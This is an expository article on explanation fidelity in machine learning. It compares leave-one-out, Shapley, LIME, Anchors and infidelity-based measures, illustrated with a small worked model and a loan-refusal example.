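# Explanation fidelity: how closely explanations match the model, and how this is measured

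## Models, explanations and what fidelity means

In machine learning, an explanation is an account of why a model produced a given output. Modern models carry out too many calculations for anyone to follow, so researchers compute something simpler, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most or a short piece of text. This simpler account leaves things out, and some of what remains may be wrong. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. "Faithfulness" means the same thing and appears in the names of several measures.

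A lender in the United States that turns down a consumer credit application must state its principal reasons. Suppose a model scores an application, the lender refuses the loan, and the letter gives three reasons: a past delinquency, too many recent credit inquiries and a short credit history. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement still stands (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

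The three reasons are true of the model only if it used those factors. The applicant could also take the letter to mean that the score would improve if the three problems went away, or that these problems were enough for a refusal whatever else was in the file. The letter can be true on one of these readings and false on the other. Shanklin and colleagues think this difficulty is general, because fidelity is a form of accuracy, one can only check accuracy against a definite claim, and a bare list of factors doesn't specify the claim.

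### Scores, baselines and attributions

To test any such claim, a researcher needs a model score, the number whose changes the explanation accounts for. This is usually the probability of the predicted class or its log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability). In the loan case, the score could be the log-odds of default, so a higher score counts against the applicant. An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature, representing how much each feature contributed to the score.

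A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to a baseline, the value that replaces the feature's actual value for comparison. A lender cannot delete an applicant's credit history and run the model on what is left, so it has to substitute a baseline such as zero, the average over all applicants, or the figure for a typical approved applicant.

An artificial model with three features and the score f = 2a + b + ac illustrates how attributions work. The input is a = b = c = 1 and the baseline is 0 for every feature, so the score is 4 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

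The simplest attribution is the leave-one-out value, which is the fall in the score when one feature is reset to its baseline and the rest stay as they are. Resetting a lowers the score from 4 to 1, and resetting b or c alone lowers it to 3, so the leave-one-out values are (3, 1, 1). They add up to 5, which is more than the whole score of 4.

The gradient measures how fast the score responds to a very small change in each feature. Here it is 2 + c = 3 for a, 1 for b, and a = 1 for c. These match the leave-one-out values because f is linear in each feature when the others are fixed. In a curved model, the two measures can differ. If income has pushed a score to its maximum, the gradient for income is zero, although removing income could lower the score substantially.

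The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the joint payoff of a cooperative game among its players. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes it as a random process that starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time in random order, and credits each feature with the change it makes when added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, of which there are six for three features.

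| Order of arrival | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are (2.5, 1, 0.5), and they add up to exactly 4. For d features the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

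where N is the set of all features, v(S) is the score with only the features in S present, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before feature i. The formula needs the score for all 2^d combinations of features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features, which is already more than a million combinations.

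The two sets of numbers differ because of the product ac, which adds 1 to the score only when a and c are both present. Leave-one-out credits the full 1 to a and again to c, since removing either feature removes it. The Shapley value splits the 1 equally between them. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives a formula in which a feature receives its own effect, half of every two-way joint effect it takes part in, a third of every three-way one, and so on. So a receives 2 + ½, and c, which has no effect alone, receives ½.

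The way Shapley values split a joint effect can determine which reasons an applicant sees in a refusal letter. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks the factors with the largest Shapley values. They imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit utilization together add 4 to the log-odds of default, though neither adds anything alone. A delinquency independently adds 3, and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and utilization, so a letter with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was a clerical error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

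Leave-one-out values are not generally more reliable than Shapley values. Suppose a model applies a single penalty of 4 if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Removing one factor leaves the penalty in place, so both leave-one-out values are 0. The Shapley values split the penalty equally, giving 2 to each factor.

The baseline matters as much as the method. If the baseline in the small model already has c = 1, c contributes nothing to the difference and the Shapley values become (3, 1, 0). Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case and conclude that both answers are valid because they answer different questions. For loan refusals, Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline close to the approval threshold, since the letter has to explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. The Wells Fargo illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each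 predictor.

### What fidelity is not

Definitions of fidelity differ slightly in what an explanation should match. For Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a faithful explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Shanklin and colleagues refer instead to the model's behaviour for a particular input. Two models could return identical scores for every input through different internal steps, and a test that uses only scores could not tell them apart. Nobody can observe a reasoning process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. For attributions, they usually perturb the input, which means changing it deliberately to see how the score changes. For a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, they usually measure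 how closely its predictions match the original's. Different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that fidelity should be a matter of degree. An explanation is by definition an approximation that loses information, so a critic can always find an input where it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

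Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is true of the model. A true reason can be unconvincing. For example, the CFPB tells lenders to disclose "age of automobile" if the system scored it, even when the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the opposite case with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model works. They conclude that tests of fidelity should not involve human judgement, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

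Experiments with real users give similar results. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 analysts, some of them professional fraud reviewers, and compared eight variants of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in absent features. The variant with a baseline of zero had the best average result in a test that removes the top-ranked features, though its lead was small relative to the spread of the results. But analysts were less likely to call it clear, with odds 0.57 times the average. Another variant raised the odds of higher reported confidence by 58% compared with no explanation, but accuracy did not improve.

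Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the model, so it is also separate from accuracy, which measures how often the model is right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing in which a coloured square in the corner usually indicated the correct class. The classifiers learned to use the square, so an explanation that highlights it is faithful and exposes a bad model. When the researchers also trained a classifier on images with the background masked out, it performed better once a misleading background stopped predicting the answer, but the measured fidelity of all six explanation methods fell. Training that pushed the explanations towards the clothing made them look better, raising the average share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points, but it raised average accuracy by at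 most 1.6 points.

A faithful explanation of an accurate model is not enough to give knowledge of the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who explain an accurate model to learn about nature. A model can predict outcomes perfectly from correlations that play no part in the mechanism, and a perfect explanation of the model would then describe those correlations. Evidence about the mechanism has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on the phenomenon itself.

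Stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) observes that a program that returned the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable, however wrong the explanation was. According to *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), when similar inputs receive different explanations, it is not credible that all of them are correct. But *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) argues that explanations should differ wherever the model behaves differently, which seems right. For example, a model might ignore collateral on loans up to 10,000 and weigh it heavily above that. Requests for 9,990 and 10,010 would then need different explanations, even though they are nearly identical. Instability is therefore a warning sign mainly when the model behaves the same way on both inputs.

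### Three gaps

An exact explanation is what a method's definition prescribes, computed without shortcuts. Errors can arise in three ways before an explanation reaches its reader. The exact explanation may not match the model, an explanation computed with shortcuts may not match the exact one, and a stored explanation may not match a newly computed one.

Even an exactly computed Shapley value may not be faithful to the model. In the small model, the exact Shapley value of c is 0.5, but removing c lowers the output by 1. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes the stronger criticism that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to the prediction and non-zero for one that is irrelevant. The paper counts a feature as relevant if it appears in some irreducible rule that guarantees the prediction.

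A feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when it alone guarantees the output, as a model with two switches shows. The model outputs 1 whenever switch A is on. When A is off, it outputs 2 if switch B is on and −2 if B is off. Suppose both are on, so the output is 1, and treat an absent switch as equally likely to be on or off. With both absent, the average output is 0.5. Adding A first raises the average by 0.5, and adding B then changes nothing. Adding B first raises it by 1, to 1.5, and adding A then lowers it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives A a Shapley value of (0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0 and B a value of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. These values correctly describe shifts in an average, but someone who reads them as a ranking of what fixed this output will wrongly choose B over A.

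In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a broader result about every attribution method, including the Shapley value, that is linear in the model and whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. For moderately rich classes of model, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question first, after which running the model many times can work better than a complex attribution method.

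Exact explanations can take a lot of computation, so faster methods approximate them. Approximation error is the difference between the two results. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured it separately from fidelity. They trained amortized explainers, which output an attribution in one pass, and compared their output with a slow reference calculation. The top feature matched about 90% of the time with the zero baseline, but 53% of the time with a variant that fills in absent features from hypothetical cases with a chosen outcome.

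A method can approximate a quantity perfectly and still explain the model poorly if that quantity doesn't answer the question. Suppose we want to know the effect of removing c, which is 1. A fast method that returns c's exact Shapley value, 0.5, has no approximation error but understates the effect by 0.5. A less accurate method might return (2.8, 1, 0.8), which differs from the exact Shapley values but is closer than they are to the true effects of single removals, (3, 1, 1).

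A stored explanation, computed earlier for another input or model version, can differ from one computed in full for the current input and model. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) sets four conditions for reusing a stored explanation. The new input must resemble the old one, the prediction must be the same, the model version must be current or the explanation must be confirmed as still valid, and the explanation must reach a required level of fidelity on the new input.

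An explanation can fail the last condition even when the predictions match. Suppose the small model approves any case with a score above 2.5, and a new case has a = b = 1 and c = 0. Its score is 3, so the decision is the same as before. The Shapley values for the new case are (2, 1, 0), but the stored ones, (2.5, 1, 0.5), still give credit to c, which is now absent.

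## Simple models that imitate the original

A surrogate is a model that imitates the original and is simple enough for people to read as an explanation of it. It can be a short decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a weighted sum of a few features. The oldest measure of fidelity is how often the surrogate and the original give the same output.

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes Trepan, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. Trepan needs no access to the network's internals. It runs the network on as many made-up examples as it needs and extends the tree where the estimated gain in agreement between tree and network is largest. Craven and Shavlik capped each tree at 15 decision points, then counted how many unseen examples the tree and the network put in the same class.

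| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity of tree to network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter task, the tree agreed with the correct answers more often than it agreed with the network it was copying.

For a classifier f, a surrogate g and n test inputs, this measure is

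$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i) = f(x_i)\}}{n}$$

It ignores any difference that leaves the label unchanged, as Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, point out. When the output is a number, researchers use the squared error, (f(x) − g(x))², often rescaled as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar f)^2}$$

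where f̄ is the original's average output. An R² of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than the best constant guess. It can also be negative.

A useless surrogate can still agree with the model in most cases. Suppose a lender's model approves 90 of 100 applicants. A surrogate that always answers "approve" has a fidelity of 0.90, although it doesn't show what separates the ten refusals from the approvals. A constant surrogate would have an R² of 0 at best, but the classification formula has no such correction. A fidelity of 0.90 therefore means little unless we also know how often the model gives its most common answer.

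A surrogate can beat that benchmark and still give the wrong reason. Suppose the model decides based only on income and refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000. Eight of the ten people it refuses live in one postcode, and so do three of the 90 it approves. A surrogate that refuses everyone in that postcode, and no one else, disagrees with the model on only five applicants: the two low earners who live elsewhere and the three higher earners who live there. Its fidelity is 0.95, but the model would still refuse a low earner who moved out of the postcode.

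The mistake shows up when the test inputs break the link between postcode and income. If each applicant receives a random postcode from the same hundred, agreement falls to 0.11 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.90 = 0.81, which is worse than always approving.

Yang, Du and Hu (2019) argue in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* that a surrogate of this kind cannot have full fidelity, because it usually works differently from the original. If the surrogate is used in place of the original, the explanation describes the deployed model exactly. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the last layers of their image classifiers with a simpler approximation lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

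### Copying the model near one input

A surrogate for a whole model is often either inaccurate or too big to read. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) take on the easier task of fitting a linear model that imitates the original only near one input. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), has four steps.

1. Describe the input x by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
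2. Create thousands of variants by switching off parts at random, and run the original model on each variant z.
3. Weight each variant by its closeness to x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a weighted sum g that uses at most K parts and has the smallest weighted error.

In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

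$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where z′ lists which parts are present in z, and Ω is a penalty that rules out any g with more than K parts. Finding the best K parts exactly is too slow, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero, and then refits the weights. The weights are the explanation. The error that remains is an estimate of how unfaithful it is, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this estimate to the user.

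LIME's first step limits what it can explain. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image.

The model f = 2a + b + ac, with the input a = b = c = 1, is small enough to work through completely because the input has only eight variants. If D² is the number of features switched off, the best linear surrogates are as follows.

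| Kernel width σ | Weights of a, b, c | Surrogate's score at the input (true score 4) | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (all variants count equally) | 2.50, 1, 0.50 | 3.75 | 0.968 |
| 1 | 2.73, 1, 0.73 | 3.93 | 0.979 |
| 0.5 | 2.98, 1, 0.98 | 4.00 | 0.998 |

The widest neighbourhood gives the Shapley values, which happens here because the model's only joint effect involves just two features. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the weights approach the leave-one-out values, (3, 1, 1). All three surrogates have a high R², but the largest of their weights for c is almost twice the smallest.

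In this model a smaller neighbourhood gives a better fit, but this does not always hold in real uses of LIME. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained to classify wines. LIME's version for tables sets σ, the neighbourhood width, to 0.75, with no stated reason. At 0.1 every weight was zero, and moving from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. For the two wines whose curves they plotted, R² never rose above 0.6 at any width.

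The zeros arise because LIME creates its variants first and weights them afterwards. With a very narrow kernel, almost all the weight falls on the original input, and a single point cannot determine a slope. Gaudel and colleagues instead draw the variants from a neighbourhood of the chosen size, so that for a smooth model the fitted coefficients approach the gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks. This helps little with a random forest, because its output is flat between sudden jumps and the gradient there is zero.

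A kernel can also be too wide. *OptiLIME* (2020) uses a wavy curve to illustrate that a line fitted over too large a neighbourhood may not follow the model there. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measured the fidelity of LIME surrogates within different distances of the input, on data shaped like two interlocking crescents. Fidelity was significantly worse at short distances than at long ones, so a surrogate can score well over a wide area but fit poorly around the input being explained.

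There is no widely accepted rule for choosing the width, according to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024). There is also no standard way to report the result. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² on perturbed samples around the input, and *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) averages R² over all test cases, which can hide individual failures. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) computes the root mean squared error over 50,000 samples within a fixed radius. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its neighbourhood is also reported, and figures from different papers are rarely comparable.

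Ribeiro and colleagues also checked LIME's explanations against known answers. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews using at most ten words per review. LIME, which could also list ten words, recovered more than 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to models that depend on a few words, but the same check isn't available for a large neural network, because the words it relies on aren't known.

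### Rules that state where they apply

LIME's weights don't tell the reader how far they apply. In the sentence "This movie is not bad", the word "not" pushes a sentiment model towards "positive", but it would be a mistake to expect the same in "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed if-then rules instead, such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". They judge a rule A by two numbers:

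$$\text{precision}(A) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ holds for } z\bigr), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P(A \text{ holds for } z)$$

Across random variants of the input, precision is how often the model gives the same answer when the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies. The algorithm looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that very probably reach a set precision (0.95 in the paper).

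In the loan example, "income of at least 30,000" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.90 as a rule for approval. Among the actual applicants, "lives outside the postcode" has a precision of 0.98, since the model approves 87 of the 89 people it covers. But for tables of data, Ribeiro and colleagues measure precision on new rows, keeping the features in the rule fixed and drawing the rest of the row from the whole dataset. Income is then no longer correlated with postcode, so the rule's precision drops to 0.90 and it fails.

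"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" compared Anchors with LIME on three datasets and three types of model, by simulating users who apply an explanation to predict the model's output on new cases. Predictions from Anchors were right 93–100% of the time on average, against 66–81% for LIME when the simulated user applied its weights to every case. However, each Anchors rule covered only 1–29% of cases on average.

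A study with 26 students found a similar trade-off. In one task, the students had to predict a model's answers to questions about a picture. After seeing one Anchors rule, they attempted 32% of the questions and got 93% of those right. After seeing one LIME explanation, they attempted 72% and got 58% of those right, slightly below the 62% they got right with no explanation.

Rules become long near a decision boundary, where almost any change flips the model's prediction. One rule needed nine conditions to explain the prediction for a person whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. A rule that lists every feature always has perfect precision but covers almost nobody else.

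### Why average agreement does not secure the reason

Precision can be low even when fidelity is high. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, extended the idea of precision to linear surrogates and compared it with fidelity on the same explanations. In their setting every feature is −1 or 1, outputs lie between −1 and 1, and a surrogate is a list of weights w that predicts w·z, the weighted sum of the features. They define two errors:

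$$F(w) = E\bigl[\tfrac14 (w\cdot z - f(z))^2\bigr], \qquad R(w) = E\bigl[\tfrac14 (f(z) - f(x))^2 \mid w\cdot z = w\cdot x\bigr]$$

F is the fidelity error, the surrogate's average error over the whole neighbourhood. R is the relevance error, which measures how much the model's output varies among the neighbours that the surrogate cannot distinguish from x. For a classifier, R is the share of those neighbours that the model labels differently from x. For a rule, it is 1 minus precision.

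Suppose a refused applicant is told that the reason was their postcode. The surrogate disagrees with the model on 5% of all applicants, but the model approves three of the 11 people in that postcode, so the relevance error is 3/11, or 0.27. The 89 applicants who live elsewhere raise the average agreement but have no bearing on this person's reason.

Koriche and colleagues require a surrogate to be anchored, meaning that it must reproduce the output it explains (w·x = f(x)). This is a separate idea from Anchors rules. LIME has no such requirement, and its surrogate for the small model above gave 3.75 when the model's score was 4.

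Anchoring creates a link between the two errors. An anchored surrogate predicts f(x) for every neighbour that matches x, so whenever the model does something else on one of them, the surrogate is wrong there too, and the mistake counts towards F. In the loan example there are five disagreements in total. Even if all five fell among the 11 people in the postcode, the relevance error could not exceed 5/11, or 0.45. The general bound for an anchored surrogate with k features is

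$$R(w) \le \frac{F(w)}{q^k}$$

where q is the probability that a feature keeps its value in a random neighbour. With five features and q = 0.73, the values in the main experiment, R can be up to 4.8 times F. A fidelity error of 0.05 therefore leaves room for a relevance error of 0.24.

Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on 16 public datasets, half for classification and half for predicting a number. They explained the networks' predictions for ten inputs from each dataset, using five features and 5,000 samples per explanation. For five of the datasets, the table compares LIME with their exact solver, which searches for the anchored surrogate with the lowest fidelity error.

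| Dataset | Fidelity error, anchored | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Medical Charges | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets. On relevance, it was worse on 15 datasets and tied on the other, with a median error 1.3 times as large.

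In all 160 cases, the output of LIME's surrogate differed from the model's at the input being explained. In seven of the 80 classification cases the gap was more than 1, enough to move a surrogate across the midpoint to the other class. LIME's lead on fidelity tended to be bigger when the gap was larger (a correlation of 0.92), which fits the researchers' explanation that LIME gains its lead by ignoring the anchoring condition. Even with 100,000 samples, LIME had a higher relevance error than the anchored methods had with 100, on all four datasets where the researchers varied the sample size.

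Results varied widely between inputs, so the gap on any single dataset is weak evidence, but the gap had the same direction on 15 of the 16 datasets, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that anchoring caused the gap. Relevance depends on which features a surrogate lists, not on their weights, unless some weights cancel out. LIME's higher error therefore means it tended to pick features that do less to determine the output. Anchoring may lead the other methods to better features, but LIME also selects features differently, and the comparison did not include the exact solver without anchoring.

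Anchoring would not reveal that the postcode surrogate's reason is wrong either, because the surrogate gives the same answer as the model for the eight refused applicants who live in that postcode. If all the low earners and nobody else lived there, the surrogate's fidelity among real applicants would be 1 and its relevance error 0. Someone would have to change an applicant's postcode, keep the income the same and run the model again to discover that the reason was wrong.

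## Testing whether attribution scores predict the model's response

We can test an attribution by treating its scores as predictions of the model's response, even though it has no output of its own to compare with the model's. If the scores describe the model correctly, the scores of any group of features should add up to the fall in the model's output when those features are reset to the baseline.

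For the model f = 2a + b + ac, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, the leave-one-out values are (3, 1, 1) and the Shapley values are (2.5, 1, 0.5). There are only seven ways to remove one or more features, so we can check the prediction from each set of scores in every case.

| Features removed | Actual drop | Leave-one-out forecast | Shapley forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
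| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a, b | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| a, c | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| b, c | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| a, b, c | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The leave-one-out forecasts are right by definition when only one input is removed. They are too high by 1 whenever a and c are both removed, because the scores for a and c each include the full value of the product ac. The Shapley forecasts are right in those cases, but they are too low by 0.5 whenever only one of a and c is removed.

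Over the three single removals, the mean squared error is 0 for leave-one-out and 0.167 for Shapley. Over all seven removals, it is 0.286 for leave-one-out and 0.143 for Shapley. Which explanation looks more faithful therefore depends on which removals are tested.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, turned this check into a general measure:

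$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = E_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here φ is the attribution and I is the amount subtracted from each feature. The forecast, Iᵀφ, is the sum of each score multiplied by the change in its feature. The expectation averages over random perturbations, whose distribution the researcher chooses. Lower values are better. The two averages above are both infidelities, with different choices of I.

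Many well-known methods are optimal for some choice of perturbation. Yeh and colleagues proved that leave-one-out values are optimal when one feature at a time is set to zero, and that the gradient is optimal when one feature is changed very slightly. Shapley values are optimal when random groups of features are removed, with a particular weighting of group sizes. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which kind of explanation scores best, so it needs a reason from outside the measure. For example, an applicant who wants to know what would happen if the lender corrected one entry in their file needs accurate predictions for single changes.

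An infidelity of 0 is often impossible. In the small model, the joint effect of a and c is not a sum of separate effects, so no three numbers can predict all seven removals exactly. The attribution with the lowest infidelity over these removals is (2.625, 1.125, 0.625), and its infidelity is still 0.089. Removing b always lowers the score by exactly 1, but this attribution assigns 1.125 to b because overstating b reduces the errors on other removals.

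Infidelity also has no natural scale. In the experiments by Yeh and colleagues, integrated gradients (a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input) had infidelities of 1.88, 16.03 and 0.24 on three image datasets. The size of the squared errors depends on how much the model score moves, so these figures don't show that the method worked best on the third dataset. It helps to compare the result with the infidelity of an all-zero attribution, which predicts no change in the score. In the small model, the all-zero attribution has an infidelity of 8, so both the Shapley and the leave-one-out values remove more than 95% of the error.

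Yeh and colleagues also tested whether explanations with lower infidelity help people identify what a model relies on. They put a picture of a bird or a frog next to a caption and trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people then saw explanations and had to say whether the model used the picture or the caption.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
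|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient, averaged over noisy copies | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Lowest possible infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The first three did no better than guessing. The fourth did much better, but it had an advantage. Its perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the image, so it measured exactly what the participants had to find out. The study supports using infidelity when we already know which alternatives to compare, but it doesn't show how to choose perturbations when we don't.

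### Correlation, Sensitivity-n and completeness

Infidelity requires the forecast to match the size of the change. Other measures only require larger forecasts to go with larger changes, a distinction that *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) uses to classify them. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation across groups S that all contain k features:

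$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname*{corr}_{|S|=k}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S\leftarrow\text{baseline}})\Bigr)$$

The notation in the last term means that the features in S take their baseline values and the rest stay as they are.

Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the attribution scores. Doubling every Shapley value in the small model leaves it unchanged, but raises the mean squared error over single removals from 0.167 to 1.667. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation either, because every group has the same number of features. For example, subtracting 1 from each leave-one-out value gives (2, 0, 0), which still has a correlation of 1 over single removals. But this attribution gives b and c no credit, and removing either of them lowers the model's score by 1.

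Faithfulness correlation is therefore suitable for checking which groups of features matter more than others, but not for checking how much they matter.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a stricter condition. An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if the forecast is exactly right for every group of n features:

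$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{S\leftarrow\text{baseline}}) \quad\text{for every } S \text{ with } |S| = n$$

In the small model, the leave-one-out values satisfy sensitivity-n only for n = 1, and the Shapley values only for n = 3. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied, including leave-one-out and integrated gradients, satisfy it for every n only if the model behaves linearly. These methods give each feature a single number, which cannot record the joint effects of several features.

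Exact success is rare, so they measure how close a method comes by computing the correlation separately for each group size n. The small model shows why it helps to look at more than one size.

| Features removed at once | Squared error, leave-one-out | Squared error, Shapley | Correlation, leave-one-out | Correlation, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
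| 3 | 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Ancona and colleagues found the same pattern in image and text classifiers. The correlation for leave-one-out values was perfect for single features and fell steadily as they removed more features at once. They recommend integrated gradients and similar methods when the combined effect of many features matters. In one shallow text classifier, where words contributed almost independently, all the methods gave the same results.

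When n equals the total number of features, only one group is left and Sensitivity-n becomes completeness:

$$\sum_{i}\phi_i = f(x) - f(\text{baseline})$$

The Shapley values satisfy completeness, but the leave-one-out values don't. Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so an attribution can satisfy it and still credit the wrong feature. For example, (0, 0, 4) satisfies it, although c does nothing without a. In *Soft Local Completeness*, Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) agree that completeness over the whole input isn't enough for a faithful explanation, and propose also encouraging the sums to match within smaller regions of the input.

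For many methods, passing is also guaranteed in advance. Sarpong and Commey point out that the completeness of integrated gradients is a theorem about the method rather than a finding about any particular model. Passing therefore doesn't show how well the explanation fits the model, but failing can reveal an error in the calculation. For example, DeepLIFT, a faster method whose results are usually close to those of integrated gradients, was designed to satisfy completeness, but Ancona and colleagues found that it doesn't in networks that multiply features together.

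### How many perturbations are enough?

Nobody can check every removal in a large model, and perturbations that add random noise have no end. Researchers therefore use Monte Carlo estimation. They draw m perturbations at random, run the model on each one, compute the squared error of each forecast and take the average. The typical size of the sampling error in this average is its standard error:

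$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the squared errors. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs of the model.

Suppose we had drawn 20 removals at random, with replacement, from the seven in the small model instead of checking them all. The estimated infidelity of leave-one-out would average 0.286, with a standard error of 0.10. If we scored both explanations on the same 20 draws, leave-one-out would have the lower estimate about 11% of the time, even though its true infidelity is twice as high.

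To compare two explainers, it is best to test both on the same perturbations and calculate the standard error from the differences in their squared errors. If both explainers fail on the same perturbations, much of the noise cancels out. But in the small model the two explanations never fail on the same removal, so sharing 100 draws raises the standard error of the difference to 0.055, from 0.047 with separate draws. The true gap of 0.143 is still 2.6 times the larger standard error, which is usually enough to tell the two apart.

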